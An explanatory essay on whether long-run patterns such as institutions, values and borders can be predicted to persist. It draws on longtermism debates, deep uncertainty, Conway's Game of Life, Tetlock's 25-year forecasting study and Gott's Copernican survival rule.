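# Planning under deep uncertainty about which long-run patterns will persist

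## What is uncertain about which patterns will last?

Claims about the far future usually assume that some pattern will last. For example, someone might expect democracy to govern most of the world in the year 3000, or hope that distant descendants will still dislike cruelty. A pattern here is any feature of the world that can continue or end, such as an institution, a custom, a value, a type of organism or a trend. Persistence is how long a pattern, or the effect of an action, lasts. Philosophers, forecasters and decision analysts have asked whether anyone can predict which patterns will persist, and what a planner should do if nobody can. Much of the recent argument comes from the debate over longtermism, the view that people have a moral obligation to make the far future better.

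A sceptic of longtermism argued that history is too chaotic for anyone to know what the far future will look like. When the sceptic later posted *Longtermism seems like a religion* on the web forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that the examples in that earlier argument all came from culture and human organisation. The commenter agreed that nobody can reason about those on long timelines, so "democracy will last for eons" is a poor bet. But the commenter thought it safer to claim that there will probably be sapient life in the future, and that the most aggressive and robust self-replicators will probably take over the universe.

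The sceptic still thought the claim about self-replicators was too strong, and could not say how likely sapient life was to survive or re-emerge without knowing what humans will do to the world. The sceptic compared the universe to the Game of Life, a grid simulation in which some starting layouts grow into enormous worlds and others die out. The sceptic added that nobody can re-run the universe to check.

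They also disagreed about value drift, which is change over time in what people, institutions or other agents aim at. The commenter thought that wanting to live and to have children is so useful to living things that it is hard to imagine it drifting. The sceptic answered that many demographers expect the world's population to start shrinking this century because people value having children less than they did. This is a decent reply because a value the commenter thought safe already seems to be changing. It does not establish that the value will disappear, since people who want children tend to have more of them, and selection could therefore favour that desire.

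### Particulars, kinds and constraints

Part of the trouble is that the two were discussing different types of claims. A long-run claim can be about a particular thing, such as "the French Republic will exist in the year 3000." It can be about a kind of thing, such as "states will exist then." Or it can be about a constraint on everything, such as the limits of physics or the fact that whatever reproduces more becomes more common.

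In the earlier article *Why I'm skeptical of longtermism*, the sceptic imagines putting a rock on the ground in the middle of nowhere. It will be there tomorrow and, if it is heavy, probably next year, but nobody should have much confidence about where it will be in a million years. This seems right about a single rock, but much less right about rocks in general. A geologist can be fairly sure that the Earth will still have plenty of them, and can also say that wind and water will wear them down, without knowing where any one of them will end up.

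Kinds look safer than single cases partly because uncertainty is smaller in groups, as the economist Frank Knight observed in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He added that even cases with no calculable odds show some regularity when grouped by a common element. For example, he noted that a producer who sells to many people can foresee their wants more accurately than one consumer can foresee his own.

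A kind survives as long as one member does, so it can be much more likely to last than any particular member. Suppose there are 200 states, each with an independent 1% chance of lasting the next thousand years. The chance that at least one lasts is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. This leaves out any new states established in that time.

That result depends mostly on the independence assumption. If all 200 states survive or fail together, the chance drops back to 1%. The same problem affects the commenter's claim about sapient life. It sounds like a claim about a kind, but the only known civilisation-building members of that kind live on one planet, where a single disaster could reach them all, so it has much of the fragility of a claim about a particular. The commenter partly conceded this, allowing that the extinction-level threats on which sapient life's survival depends might turn out to be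 as hard to reason about as the details of human organisation.

Constraints look like the safest patterns to rely on, because no historical event can remove them, but a planner learns very little from them. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will certainly go extinct at some point, if only because of the heat death of the universe, the final state in which no usable energy remains. That prediction is about as secure as any about humanity, but it is useless for choosing a policy because it holds under every policy.

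Differential reproduction has the same problem. Other things equal, variants that leave more copies become more common, which is close to a truth of arithmetic. But that doesn't establish the commenter's claim that the *aggressive* replicators would win. Which traits win depends on the surroundings, and what those will be centuries from now is in dispute.

A prediction that is compatible with more futures is generally more likely to be true, but less useful. "There will be states in the year 3000" would be true in a world of peaceful republics or of slave empires. Someone choosing between two constitutions needs a prediction that bears on the difference between them, and it will usually have to be more specific.

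Some prediction is still possible. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that some aspects of the future are more predictable than others. He adds that even someone who wants to give up forecasting and simply build healthy institutions that can learn from experience has to predict which institutions will be healthy, and expect past lessons to apply in the future.

It is also hard to decide what counts as the same pattern. In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) sort the possible paths of civilisation into four classes: a continued status quo, catastrophe, radical technological transformation, and expansion into space. They think the status quo is unlikely to last into the distant future, especially given the eventual effects of astronomical processes. But they admit that "status quo" is fuzzy, since it could mean continuity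 in the state of the world, in its trends, or in the way the trends are changing. For example, world population is growing at a decreasing rate, so the slowdown is continuing even though the population's size and growth rate are both changing. They also leave open whether today's civilisation continues the status quo of 20 or 30 years ago.

Their definition of human civilisation covers any civilisation that traces back to the current human population, including one led by a descendant species or by engineered beings. This is reasonable for their purposes, but it makes the claim that human civilisation will persist easier to satisfy and less informative. Someone who claims that a pattern will last should say what would count as its ending.

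### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Knight used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of instances, by calculation, as with dice, or from statistics, as with insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases where nobody can form such a group, generally because the situation is too unusual. How long a democracy will last falls between the two. There have been many democracies, but no comparable group has lasted a thousand years under modern conditions.

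Deep uncertainty is a broader idea. The standard definition comes from Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the American policy research organisation RAND. In their sense, people face deep uncertainty when at least one of three things is unknown to the analysts or in dispute among those deciding:

- the right model of how the important variables interact;
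- the probabilities to attach to the key variables and parameters in the models;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

They took the phrase from a talk on climate policy by the economist Kenneth Arrow, but the precise definition is their own. The phrase has stayed in use. For example, *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, an article on water planning, applies the same idea to physical and social conditions that planners cannot predict.

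Deep uncertainty differs from Knight's uncertainty in two ways. The first is that Knight's uncertainty is about missing odds, while deep uncertainty can also involve a missing model or a dispute about what is good. For example, people deciding whether to spend money now to protect democracy in three hundred years may disagree about what keeps democracies alive (wealth, military competition, habit), about the odds, and about whether whatever replaced democracy would be worse. The second is that disagreement alone is enough for deep uncertainty, so a committee can face it even if each member is perfectly confident.

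One might reply that people can always assign a probability. Knight himself thought that, in a single case, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to how people act, because they turn their hunches into something like odds anyway. Standard decision analysis does this formally by combining a model with subjective probabilities. The forum sceptic expected longtermists to argue similarly that everyone should give at least some non-trivial probability to an enormous future, and answered that "we have deeper uncertainty than that."

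This argument is thin because it doesn't say what a person who still has to choose should do instead. Lempert and colleagues offer more, warning that analysis may end in gridlock when people who share a decision can't agree on the assumptions, and that even if they do agree, the plan that looks best under those assumptions may fail as soon as something unexpected happens. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, adds that advice based on predictions can also undermine trust under these conditions.

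People can often use experience to deal with deep uncertainty. A fire chief who has seen many fires quickly recognises a new one as a familiar type, picks a response and runs through it mentally before acting. Long-run planners can't do this, because nobody has watched many planetary civilisations age. Ordinary planning also covers much shorter periods. At the time of the RAND study, defence analysis more than 15 years ahead was virtually nonexistent, and official energy forecasts rarely went past 20 years.

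### How patterns end, spread and harden

Four terms come up constantly in arguments about persistence.

A hazard rate is the chance, per unit of time, that something that still exists will end. If one in five of a town's restaurants closes each year, their hazard rate is 20% a year.

A selection pressure is a condition under which some variants spread or survive more than others because of their traits. For example, weekly mowing cuts down tall plants before they can seed, so low-growing plants like clover and daisies come to make up most of the lawn.

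Path dependence means that a later outcome depends on earlier events that could have gone differently. For example, the first person to cross a snowy field picks a route more or less at random, and everyone afterwards walks in the same tracks.

Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely for some feature of civilisation. Pouring the foundations of a house is similar, because the owners could choose almost any floor plan beforehand but afterwards can mostly change only details such as the paint.

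Small differences in a hazard rate produce large differences in the chance of survival over long periods. An institution with a constant 1% chance of ending each year has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). At 0.1% a year, the chance is about 37%. Watching one institution survive for a century would do little to distinguish the two rates, because it would have a 37% chance of surviving that long at the higher rate and a 90% chance at the lower one.

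Selection pressures are forecasters' best hope for predicting which patterns will last. If a selection pressure is robust, meaning that it favours the same traits across a wide range of possible futures, forecasters can predict those traits without predicting the history in between. The predicted outcome may be unwelcome. Guive Assadi, a writer on the long-run future, uses the term "evolutionary future" for a future that competition shapes in a direction almost no one would have chosen.

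Path dependence, on the other hand, is a reason to doubt that patterns will last. The sceptic suggests that if Mesopotamia had been slightly less fertile, Greece and Rome would have had very different religions and today's world would be unrecognisable. Commenters under the article replied that the economy returned to its long-run trend around the Second World War and that humanity has been expanding for some 12,000 years. Another participant asked whether the economy would have done the same had the Axis won, and said that small changes can radically alter the world even when there are trends.

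That last point seems correct, and it suggests that the two sides may be right about different patterns. Total output could return to trend after almost any war, while the religion, borders and laws of the people producing it depend on who won. After lock-in, a feature's future is easier to predict, but the lock-in itself may depend on accidents that nobody could have foreseen.

### Why planners care about persistence

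The plainest reason is that an effect which lasts longer usually matters more. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, split the value of any feature of the world into two factors:

value = significance × persistence

Significance is the feature's average value per unit of time, and persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency concerns how much of the total value someone can credit to a particular action. Suppose a campaign wins a law worth 10 units a year, and the law lasts 50 years, for a total of 500 units. If another government would have passed it ten years later, and it would have ended on the same date, the campaign can claim credit only for the first ten years, or 100 units.

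If an effect has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of ending each year, its expected lifetime is one divided by that rate. An effect worth 10 units a year is then worth 1,000 units in expectation at a rate of 1% a year and 10,000 at 0.1%. This tenfold difference depends on a rate that is very hard to measure. Some of the hazard comes from later events that cancel the difference an earlier action made, which might be called nullifying events. For example, a librarian who saves a manuscript from one fire has achieved little if a second fire destroys it a decade later.

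Some threats get special attention because their effects would be permanent. Bostrom coined the term "existential risk" for these in 2002. He defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential," as quoted on the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page. Examples include human extinction and permanent global totalitarianism. Greaves points out that humans will go extinct eventually in any case, so only premature extinction should count as the catastrophe.

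The word "permanently" is a very strong claim about persistence. Anyone who calls a world dictatorship an existential catastrophe is predicting that it will never fall, or at least not while there is still much left to save. Predictions like this, about a particular institution, looked weakest above. The problem is smaller for extinction because an extinct species does not recover, although the sceptic could see a case for sapient life re-emerging if an asteroid wiped humans out now.

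If the two people on the forum are right, the case for preventing extinction depends less on a long future than one might think. The commenter imagined 10 billion people, replaced every 25 years, for another thousand years. That makes 400 billion future lives, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 4 billion in expectation. The sceptic rejected astronomical figures of this sort and suggested counting perhaps 75 years, which on the commenter's assumptions is three generations, or 30 billion lives. The sceptic still favoured spending enormous resources on any credible extinction threat, even though the shorter period reduces the stakes by more than a factor of ten.

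Other choices depend more on which patterns will last, and people with the same values could fund completely different things because they disagree about this. Baum and colleagues list several priorities that someone who values all welfare equally, whenever it occurs, might adopt. Preventing extinction comes first if only extinction could change civilisation's long-term path. Preventing lesser catastrophes comes first if those would also do lasting damage. Improving life in the near term comes first if the long-term path will be the same either way, or if nobody understands the effects of present actions well enough to base decisions on them.

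A planner who cannot settle that disagreement can look for a robust plan, one that does acceptably well across many plausible futures, though it may not be the best in any of them. Analysts often compare plans by their regret, which is how far a plan falls short of the best available plan in a given future. Suppose one plan scores 100 if present institutions last and 10 if they collapse, a second scores 20 and 90, and a third scores 70 and 60. The first two each have a regret of 80 in their worse future. The third is never the best choice, but its regret is 30 in both futures, and a planner can calculate these regrets without estimating the probability of collapse.

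## Can outcomes centuries ahead be forecast at all?

The forum sceptic's comparison between the universe and the Game of Life is a useful place to start, because in Life everyone knows the laws of nature. The British mathematician John Conway invented it in 1970. It runs on an endless grid of square cells, each of them live or dead, and every cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. At each step all the cells change together according to two rules:

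- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours becomes live.
- A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays live. Any other live cell dies.

The rules of Conway's Game of Life involve no chance, so the starting board determines everything that happens afterwards. Life is still hard to predict, which shows that prediction can fail even when people know the laws and nothing is random.

Forecasting is hard in practice. Conway followed small shapes in the Game of Life by hand, but one of them, the five-cell R-pentomino, went on for so long that people wrote computer programs to find out how it ended. It has a vertical line of three cells, a fourth cell to the left of the middle one, and a fifth to the right of the top one. On the first step, the middle cell dies because it has four live neighbours, and two empty cells come alive because they have exactly three, leaving six live cells.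 After the second step there are seven. The pattern takes 1,103 steps to settle, by which time it has 116 live cells and has sent out six gliders, small shapes that keep travelling diagonally unless they hit something.

If the pattern starts without the cell on the left, the other four cells turn into a six-cell ring, called a beehive, in three steps and never change again. Including that one cell increases the time the pattern takes to settle from three steps to 1,103, and it is hard to see how anyone could have guessed this by looking at the two shapes.

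Conway also wrongly conjectured that no finite pattern could keep growing forever under his own rules. He offered $50 to the first person to prove or disprove this before the end of 1970. Bill Gosper's team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won the prize in November with a pattern that produces a new glider every 30 steps.

### Why no procedure works for every pattern

Anyone can find out what happens to the R-pentomino, a starting pattern in Conway's Game of Life, by running it. But if a pattern is still changing after a million steps, it might die out on the next step or go on forever, and running it for another million may not settle which. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) states the general result that no algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out or keep live cells indefinitely.

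Conway's Game of Life can contain computers. Streams of gliders can carry signals, and their collisions can act as logic gates. *Conway's Game of Life is Omniperiodic* (2023) mentions working computers among the patterns that people have engineered. A question about the fate of a Life pattern can therefore be a question about a computer program, and mathematicians know that some of those have no general solution. The best-known example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop.

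If a procedure could always tell correctly whether a program stops, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and does the opposite of the answer. The program would run forever if the answer was "it stops" and stop if the answer was "it runs forever." Either answer would be wrong, so no such procedure can exist.

Applying the argument to Life requires building the program as a pattern and connecting its result to something visible on the board. *Self-referential basis of undecidable dynamics* (2017) sketches this with "Life in Life," an enormous pattern made of blocks that each behave like a single Life cell. Two repeating patterns represent the two possible answers, and swapping their meanings produces the contrary program.

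*More Really is Different* (2008) contrasts physics, whose complete rules nobody yet knows, with a Turing machine (the simple theoretical computer behind the halting problem), whose rules are fully known. Even so, most questions about the machine's long-term behaviour are undecidable. A complete theory of physics, or of society, would therefore not by itself make the distant future predictable.

The theorem only rules out a single method that works for every pattern, and people can still prove what will happen to many particular ones. It also applies only to questions about what will *ever* happen. Given enough time, someone could find out whether a pattern will be dead after a billion steps by running it. Three hundred years is also finite, so undecidability can't be what stops anyone from forecasting the year 2326. If it bears on longtermism at all, it bears on claims about permanence,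 such as the claim that a world dictatorship would never fall.

Over a finite period, the bigger obstacle is knowing the starting state. In Conway's Game of Life, influence travels at most one cell per step, so the state of a single cell after 1,103 steps can depend on any cell in a square 2,207 cells wide, which contains about 4.9 million cells. An error in one of them could be harmless or could change the whole outcome. Scientists call a system chaotic when small errors about its present state grow quickly. Weather is the standard example, since tiny measurement errors can spoil a simulation within weeks. If errors doubled every two days, even instruments a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

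The sceptic's argument about a less fertile Mesopotamia is an argument from chaos. It would apply even if history had no undecidable questions and historians had the right theory.

### What random boards leave behind

All of this concerns the fate of a single pattern. The situation is different if someone fills many boards at random, runs them all, and counts what remains.

Nathaniel Johnston organised a count of this kind between 2009 and 2011. In *The Online Life-Like CA Soup Search*, volunteers' computers started from random squares of 20 by 20 cells, with each cell as likely to be live as dead, and ran at least 6.4 billion of them. They found about 175 billion objects. Among those that stay in one place, whether they are still or repeating, the shares were:

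| Object | Share |
|---|---|
| Block (four cells in a square) | 33.8% |
| Blinker (three cells in a line, flipping between horizontal and vertical) | 31.4% |
| Beehive | 18.0% |
| Loaf | 5.4% |
| Boat | 5.0% |

These five make up more than 93% of the total. Of the moving objects, 99.8% were gliders. Someone who predicted that a random board would leave behind mostly blocks, blinkers and beehives would do very well over many boards, without being able to say where a single block would end up.

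The block does so well because it is stable and easy to form by accident. Each of its four cells has three live neighbours, so all of them stay live, and no empty cell beside it has more than two, so nothing new appears. Any three cells in an L shape turn into a block in one step, so many different disordered patterns end up as blocks. An object that needs 20 cells in exactly the right places might be just as stable, but it will rarely form.

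There are many types of rare object. Catagolue, a later and much larger census of about 319 trillion random boards, has found 542,283 distinct types of object, so even a forecaster who correctly predicts the common survivors will miss almost all of these types.

This suggests that historical forecasts about which traits will be common among survivors could succeed where forecasts about particular things fail. For example, most states in the year 2500, if there are any, will probably have ways to raise revenue and defend themselves, because states without them tend not to last.

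Even so, patterns that are each likely to survive may not be able to exist together. In *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared*, Gan, Li and Zhu (2026) constructed two finite patterns in the Game of Life, each of which can appear after any number of steps, given the right starting board. But no board that could still arise after arbitrarily many steps contains both patterns, however far apart they are.

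The proof works backwards in time. The first pattern requires a vertical lane of cells in every possible past, and the lane must be longer the further back you go. The second pattern is the first turned 90 degrees, so its lane is horizontal. Far enough back, the two lanes would have to cross, and one cell would have to be both live and dead. A computer had to check two of the steps, which suggests the conflict was hard to see. Similarly, a forecaster who argues separately that two institutions could each last a thousand years has not shown that they could last together.

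The analogy with history fails in several ways. Most obviously, Johnston could count billions of boards, while historians have only one history and can't rerun it. Biologists can at least grow many populations of microbes from the same ancestor and compare the results, but nobody can do this with civilisations.

The census also describes boards that began as random noise. People can place cells deliberately, and they have built patterns that random starts hardly ever produce. In 2013 Dave Greene built a Game of Life pattern that makes a complete copy of itself, including its own instructions. Counting blocks and blinkers would not have suggested that he could. People throughout history have also designed things, copied what worked, and reacted to forecasts about themselves, so a record of what survived in the past may be a poor guide once someone sets out to build something different.

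In the census, Johnston's volunteers counted what was left on the boards after the activity had died down, but human history still seems to be in its active phase, and nobody knows whether it has a settled state. The census makes it more plausible that some features of the far future are predictable, but it doesn't show which ones.

### Why old forecasts are hard to score

The other way to answer the question is to check how accurate past long-range forecasts have been, but hardly anyone has kept a usable record. Luke Muehlhauser looked for one for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, and *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* explains why he learned so little. Most writers on the subject only list examples that fit their view, choosing old predictions that look prescient if they think long-range forecasting works and embarrassing ones if they don't. A proper experiment on forecasts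 of ten years or more takes at least ten years, so Muehlhauser tried to score old forecasts instead.

Many past forecasts were too vague to judge. For example, forecasters predicted in 1964 that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others from the same year expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and could do nothing else would count.

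Precise forecasts raised a different problem, because the facts needed to check them could be missing. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000. The available sources gave figures only for other years, so the people scoring the forecast had to guess the number for 2000.

Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. Someone who gets half of their predictions right has done badly if they were 90% sure of each one, but well if they were 50% sure. There was also usually nothing to compare the forecasts with. It would have been easy to predict that world population would stay above 5 billion for another ten years, so being right shows no skill. To find out whether forecasters add anything, a researcher needs to know how a simple method, such as extending the existing trend, would have done on the same questions.

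Forecasters also had weak incentives to be accurate. Muehlhauser could find no sign that those behind even the most prominent long-range studies had ever gone back to check their predictions. Open Philanthropy then paid for a new study of more than 400 old forecasts. The study treated every forecast as a claim about roughly when something would first happen, which produced some strange verdicts. Muehlhauser advises against drawing any major conclusions from it.

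All this shows only that evidence is lacking, not that long-range forecasting fails. People sometimes cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock for the claim that it does fail. He and Dan Gardner wrote in 2015 that the accuracy of experts in his earlier research had declined toward chance five years out. Muehlhauser checked the figures and found a smaller decline than he had assumed from that description. Tetlock's earlier research had only a few ten-year results and no 25-year ones, so it provides little evidence about longer periods either way.

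### A test that took 25 years

In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997 as a sideline to his main project. Thirteen people answered in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance of various events within 5, 10 and 25 years, and all the outcomes were known by 2022.

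In one set of questions, researchers asked whether particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and confirm it with a test explosion. They left out implausible candidates such as Iceland and included only countries that had, or had once had, a weapons programme or could develop one. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Because the researchers had asked about some countries in two different years, these three countries accounted for five positive outcomes among 42 questions, a rate of 12% over 25 years.

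Only the 1997 group answered the other set of questions, about whether a country's borders would change through secession or a dispute with a neighbour. Borders changed in nine of the 40 cases (23%).

The researchers scored the answers with the Brier score, which for a single forecast is

(f − x)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. One who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

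Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so. Claiming to be certain would worsen the expected score to 0.30, because they would have a 70% chance of a perfect 0 and a 30% chance of scoring 1.

Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One always predicts no change. The other gives every country the average rate for that period, which is an unfair advantage since nobody knew those rates in advance. These are the average scores, with lower numbers better:

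| | Nuclear, 5 years | Nuclear, 10 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 5 years | Borders, 10 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Predict the average rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

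The experts were clearly better at forecasting which countries would get nuclear weapons than the non-experts, who were mostly well-educated people with other specialities. Across all three periods, the experts' average score was 0.034, against 0.057 for the non-experts (lower is better). Over 25 years, the experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the non-experts. The experts therefore distinguished better between the two groups, rather than simply giving every country a higher probability.

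On borders, expertise made no meaningful difference, with experts averaging 0.097 and non-experts 0.092. Both groups still beat the average-rate rule, but their error grew 2.5 times faster with the forecast horizon than it did on the nuclear questions. More frequent border changes alone don't explain this, because the average-rate rule worsened by about 0.08 between 5 and 25 years on both topics.

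One nuclear expert wrote in 1997 that many states could build a bomb but that powerful forces deterred them, and that South Asia and North Korea were the places to worry about. The expert expected India and Pakistan to declare themselves nuclear powers soon and thought North Korea was 5 to 10 years from a bomb. North Korea tested its first weapon nine years later. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that the answers to a few questions would reproduce most of this judgement, such as whether a country has an active programme, whether it thinks its existence is at stake, and whether allies or sanctions could dissuade it from building a bomb. They also suggest that nuclear engineering gives forecasters firmer principles than political science gives people predicting secessions.

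I̶t would be a mistake to lean on these numbers too hard.

The 1988 group included only four nuclear experts, and people counted as experts largely on their own description of their careers. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points and were told to round anything below 5% down to zero, so 65% of all the answers were zero. The researchers had picked slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, and they concede the sceptics' complaint that they were "posing easy questions in a placid period of history."

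The nuclear result has a further weakness. Across all three periods there were ten positive outcomes, and Pakistan accounts for five of them. The statistical tests compare scores across 126 combinations of country and period, but a forecaster who was right about Pakistan, India and North Korea would look good in nearly all the cases that mattered. The experts still kept their lead when the researchers rescored the answers as if Iran had also built a bomb, which is some reassurance that they weren't just lucky about three countries.

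### When the surprise arrives

A forecaster can build an excellent record in quiet times and then lose it because of a single event. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Nuclear experts put it at 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while non-experts said 13% and 18%. No such attack had happened by 2022, so the experts scored better, averaging 0.01 against the non-experts' 0.06 (lower is better).

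Tetlock and colleagues then calculated the scores for an imaginary history with a nuclear war between 1997 and 2007. With the same answers, the experts would have scored 0.85, which is worse than the non-experts' 0.73. The researchers point out that this follows from the arithmetic alone, because experts who think a disaster is less likely than everyone else does will score worse if it happens.

This matters a great deal for threats to humanity, because forecasters have the least practice with the events that would do the most damage. Nobody can tell afterwards whether the low forecasts were right. If the true risk of nuclear war had been 5% a year, the world would still have had about a 28% chance of avoiding one for 25 years. The researchers recommend a different scoring rule for such cases, the logarithmic score, which penalizes forecasters much more heavily for giving a tiny probability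 to something that then happens. That should make them more careful about saying "almost never," but it doesn't give them more practice with these events.

People also misjudge how risks build up over long periods. A constant 1% annual risk comes to 63.4% over a century. The forecasters raised their estimates for longer periods, but most of those who gave a chance of 10% or more for the first five years raised it too little. The nuclear experts came closest to what a constant risk implies. This kind of error may be modest over 25 years, but it grows over longer periods.

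### From 25 years to centuries

It is tempting to extend the results further. Tetlock and colleagues fitted a curve to the scores in which the error starts at zero and climbs towards 1:

score after t years = 1 / (1 + (t/α)^−β)

The data determine α and β, which set how soon and how steeply the error rises. On this projection, the nuclear experts would still be comfortably more accurate after 100 years than someone who always answers 50%, while forecasts about borders would lose that advantage after a little more than 50 years.

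Even for the nuclear questions, the curve can't support claims about several centuries. Drawn through the experts' published scores of 0.02 at five years and 0.05 at 25, it reaches 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, after about 575 years. But the published scores are rounded, so the five-year score could be anything from 0.015 to 0.025, and this alone shifts the estimate from about 270 years to about 1,560. Always answering 50% is also very easy to beat when events are rare, since predicting no change would have scored 0.12 over 25 years.

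Relying on the curve also means assuming that the questions will still make sense. In 1997 everyone involved knew what a nuclear weapon was, and Pakistan existed. Someone in 1697 could not have asked which countries would test one, and many of the countries on the list did not exist. A forecast for 2326 might fail because the forecaster gave the wrong odds or because it was about a kind of thing that no longer mattered. Studies covering 25 years provide almost no evidence of how often the second problem occurs.

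Something that changes little over 25 years may change a lot over 300. If the borders in the study kept changing at 23% every 25 years, only about 4% of them would go 300 years without changing. Predicting "no change", which is fairly safe over 25 years, would then almost always be wrong. It would be safe to predict that a border will change, but a planner would want to know what it will change into, which the study did not examine.

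There is even less direct evidence on century-long forecasts. The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war. Experts put it at 29% within 50 years and 40% within 100, while non-experts put it at 30% and 42%. Because the two nearly agreed, the experts' better record is no reason to revise the 100-year figure up or down. That forecast can't be fully scored until 2097, and it will then provide only one yes-or-no result.

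The 25-year study undermines the claim that nobody can forecast anything beyond a few years. The experts beat the simple rules on nuclear weapons, and both groups beat them on borders. The contrast between the two topics is probably more useful to a long-run planner than either score. Forecasts held up better where physics, engineering and a few stable motives limited what countries could do. A claim about the year 2500 would need limits at least as firm, and a reason to think they will still apply, because no forecaster's track record reaches that far.

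## Does long survival predict further survival?

The simplest forecast of how long something will last uses only its age, which forecasters can often find out even when they have no track record. If a church has stood for 800 years and the shed next to it for eight, most people would bet on the church to outlast the shed, even if they knew nothing about masonry.

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott turned this hunch into a formula. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) retells how Gott thought of it at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. Gott reasoned that nothing was special about the timing of his visit, so he was equally likely to be at any point in the Wall's total history. That gave him a 50% chance of being in the middle two quarters. The Wall would last another 24 years (three times its age) if he was at the start of that stretch, and another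 two years and eight months (a third of its age) if he was at the end. It came down 20 years later, within his range.

The general rule follows from the same assumption. Let t be a thing's age and T its total lifespan. If the present is a random moment in its life, the fraction t/T is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The thing lasts at least s more years if T is at least t + s, which means that the fraction is no greater than t/(t + s). So

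P(lasts s more years) = t/(t + s)

By this rule, anything has a 50% chance of doubling its current age and a 10% chance of reaching ten times that age. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), Gott also applied his reasoning to humanity and concluded with 95% confidence that the species will last between 0.2 million and 8 million years in total. The Copernican principle is the idea that observers shouldn't assume they occupy a special place, and Gott extended it to time.

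Gott tested the rule on plays and world leaders. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord 2023) reports that 44 plays were running on and off Broadway when Gott's paper appeared, and that 42 had closed by 2016, all within his 95% ranges. Gott also tracked the 313 world leaders in power when the paper appeared. In *Space Longevity*, he put his success rate for them at 94.55%, with one case undecided and assuming that nobody stays in office past the age of 100.

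These results are less impressive than they look, partly because the ranges can be very wide. For the musical *Cats*, Gott's rule gave a range of 100 more days to 415 more years. Ord also shows that if a forecaster always guesses that a thing's remaining life will equal its age, half the guesses will be too high and half too low, whatever the true lifespans. Suppose everyone in a town dies at exactly 80, and a forecaster makes this guess for every resident every year. The guesses are too low for people under 40 and too high for people over 40, so the errors balance, even though the forecaster predicts another 79 years for a 79-year-old.

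### Caves's objection

The physicist Carlton Caves thinks Gott's argument fails once someone knows the thing's age. Gott starts with the probability of various ages given a lifespan and ends with the probability of various lifespans given an age. That step requires a prior, meaning a view about likely lifespans before taking the age into account. For example, people expect a ten-year-old tortoise to outlive a ten-year-old dog because they already know that tortoises usually live longer than dogs.

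Gott also assumes that the observer arrives while the thing exists. Someone who turned up in Berlin at a truly random moment in history would almost certainly have found no Wall. Finding a thing in progress is therefore some evidence that it is long-lived, because long-lived things take up more of history. If w(T) is the prior probability density for a lifespan T, finding the thing in progress multiplies that density by T. Learning its age then multiplies it by 1/T, because a longer life contains more other ages at which the observer could have arrived. The two factors cancel. For lifespans of at least t, this leaves

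w(T)/Q(t)

where Q(t) is the prior chance of surviving to age t. In other words, the observer rules out lifespans shorter than the current age and rescales the rest of the prior. The randomness of the visit makes no difference.

Caves shows that Gott's predictions require a prior proportional to 1/T², which suits only things with no characteristic time scale. He thinks most human institutions do have one, because the people who run them and feel loyal to them change over a generation or a lifetime. His main example is the journal *Nature*, which was 123 years old in 1993. He compared Gott's rule with a constant hazard rate of 1 in 60 a year, and with a hazard that declines with age but keeps the 60-year time scale:

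| Chance that *Nature* lasts more than | Gott's rule | Constant hazard | Declining hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 123 more years | 50% | 12.9% | 30.5% |
| 492 more years | 20% | 0.03% | 2.9% |
| 1,107 more years | 10% | about 1 in 100 million | 0.2% |

Caves argues that the prior should include a time scale and that including one greatly changes the long-range answers, though he doesn't defend the particular numbers. *Nature* is still publishing 33 years later, but this does little to show which model is right, since Gott's rule gave that a 79% chance and the constant hazard gave it 58%.

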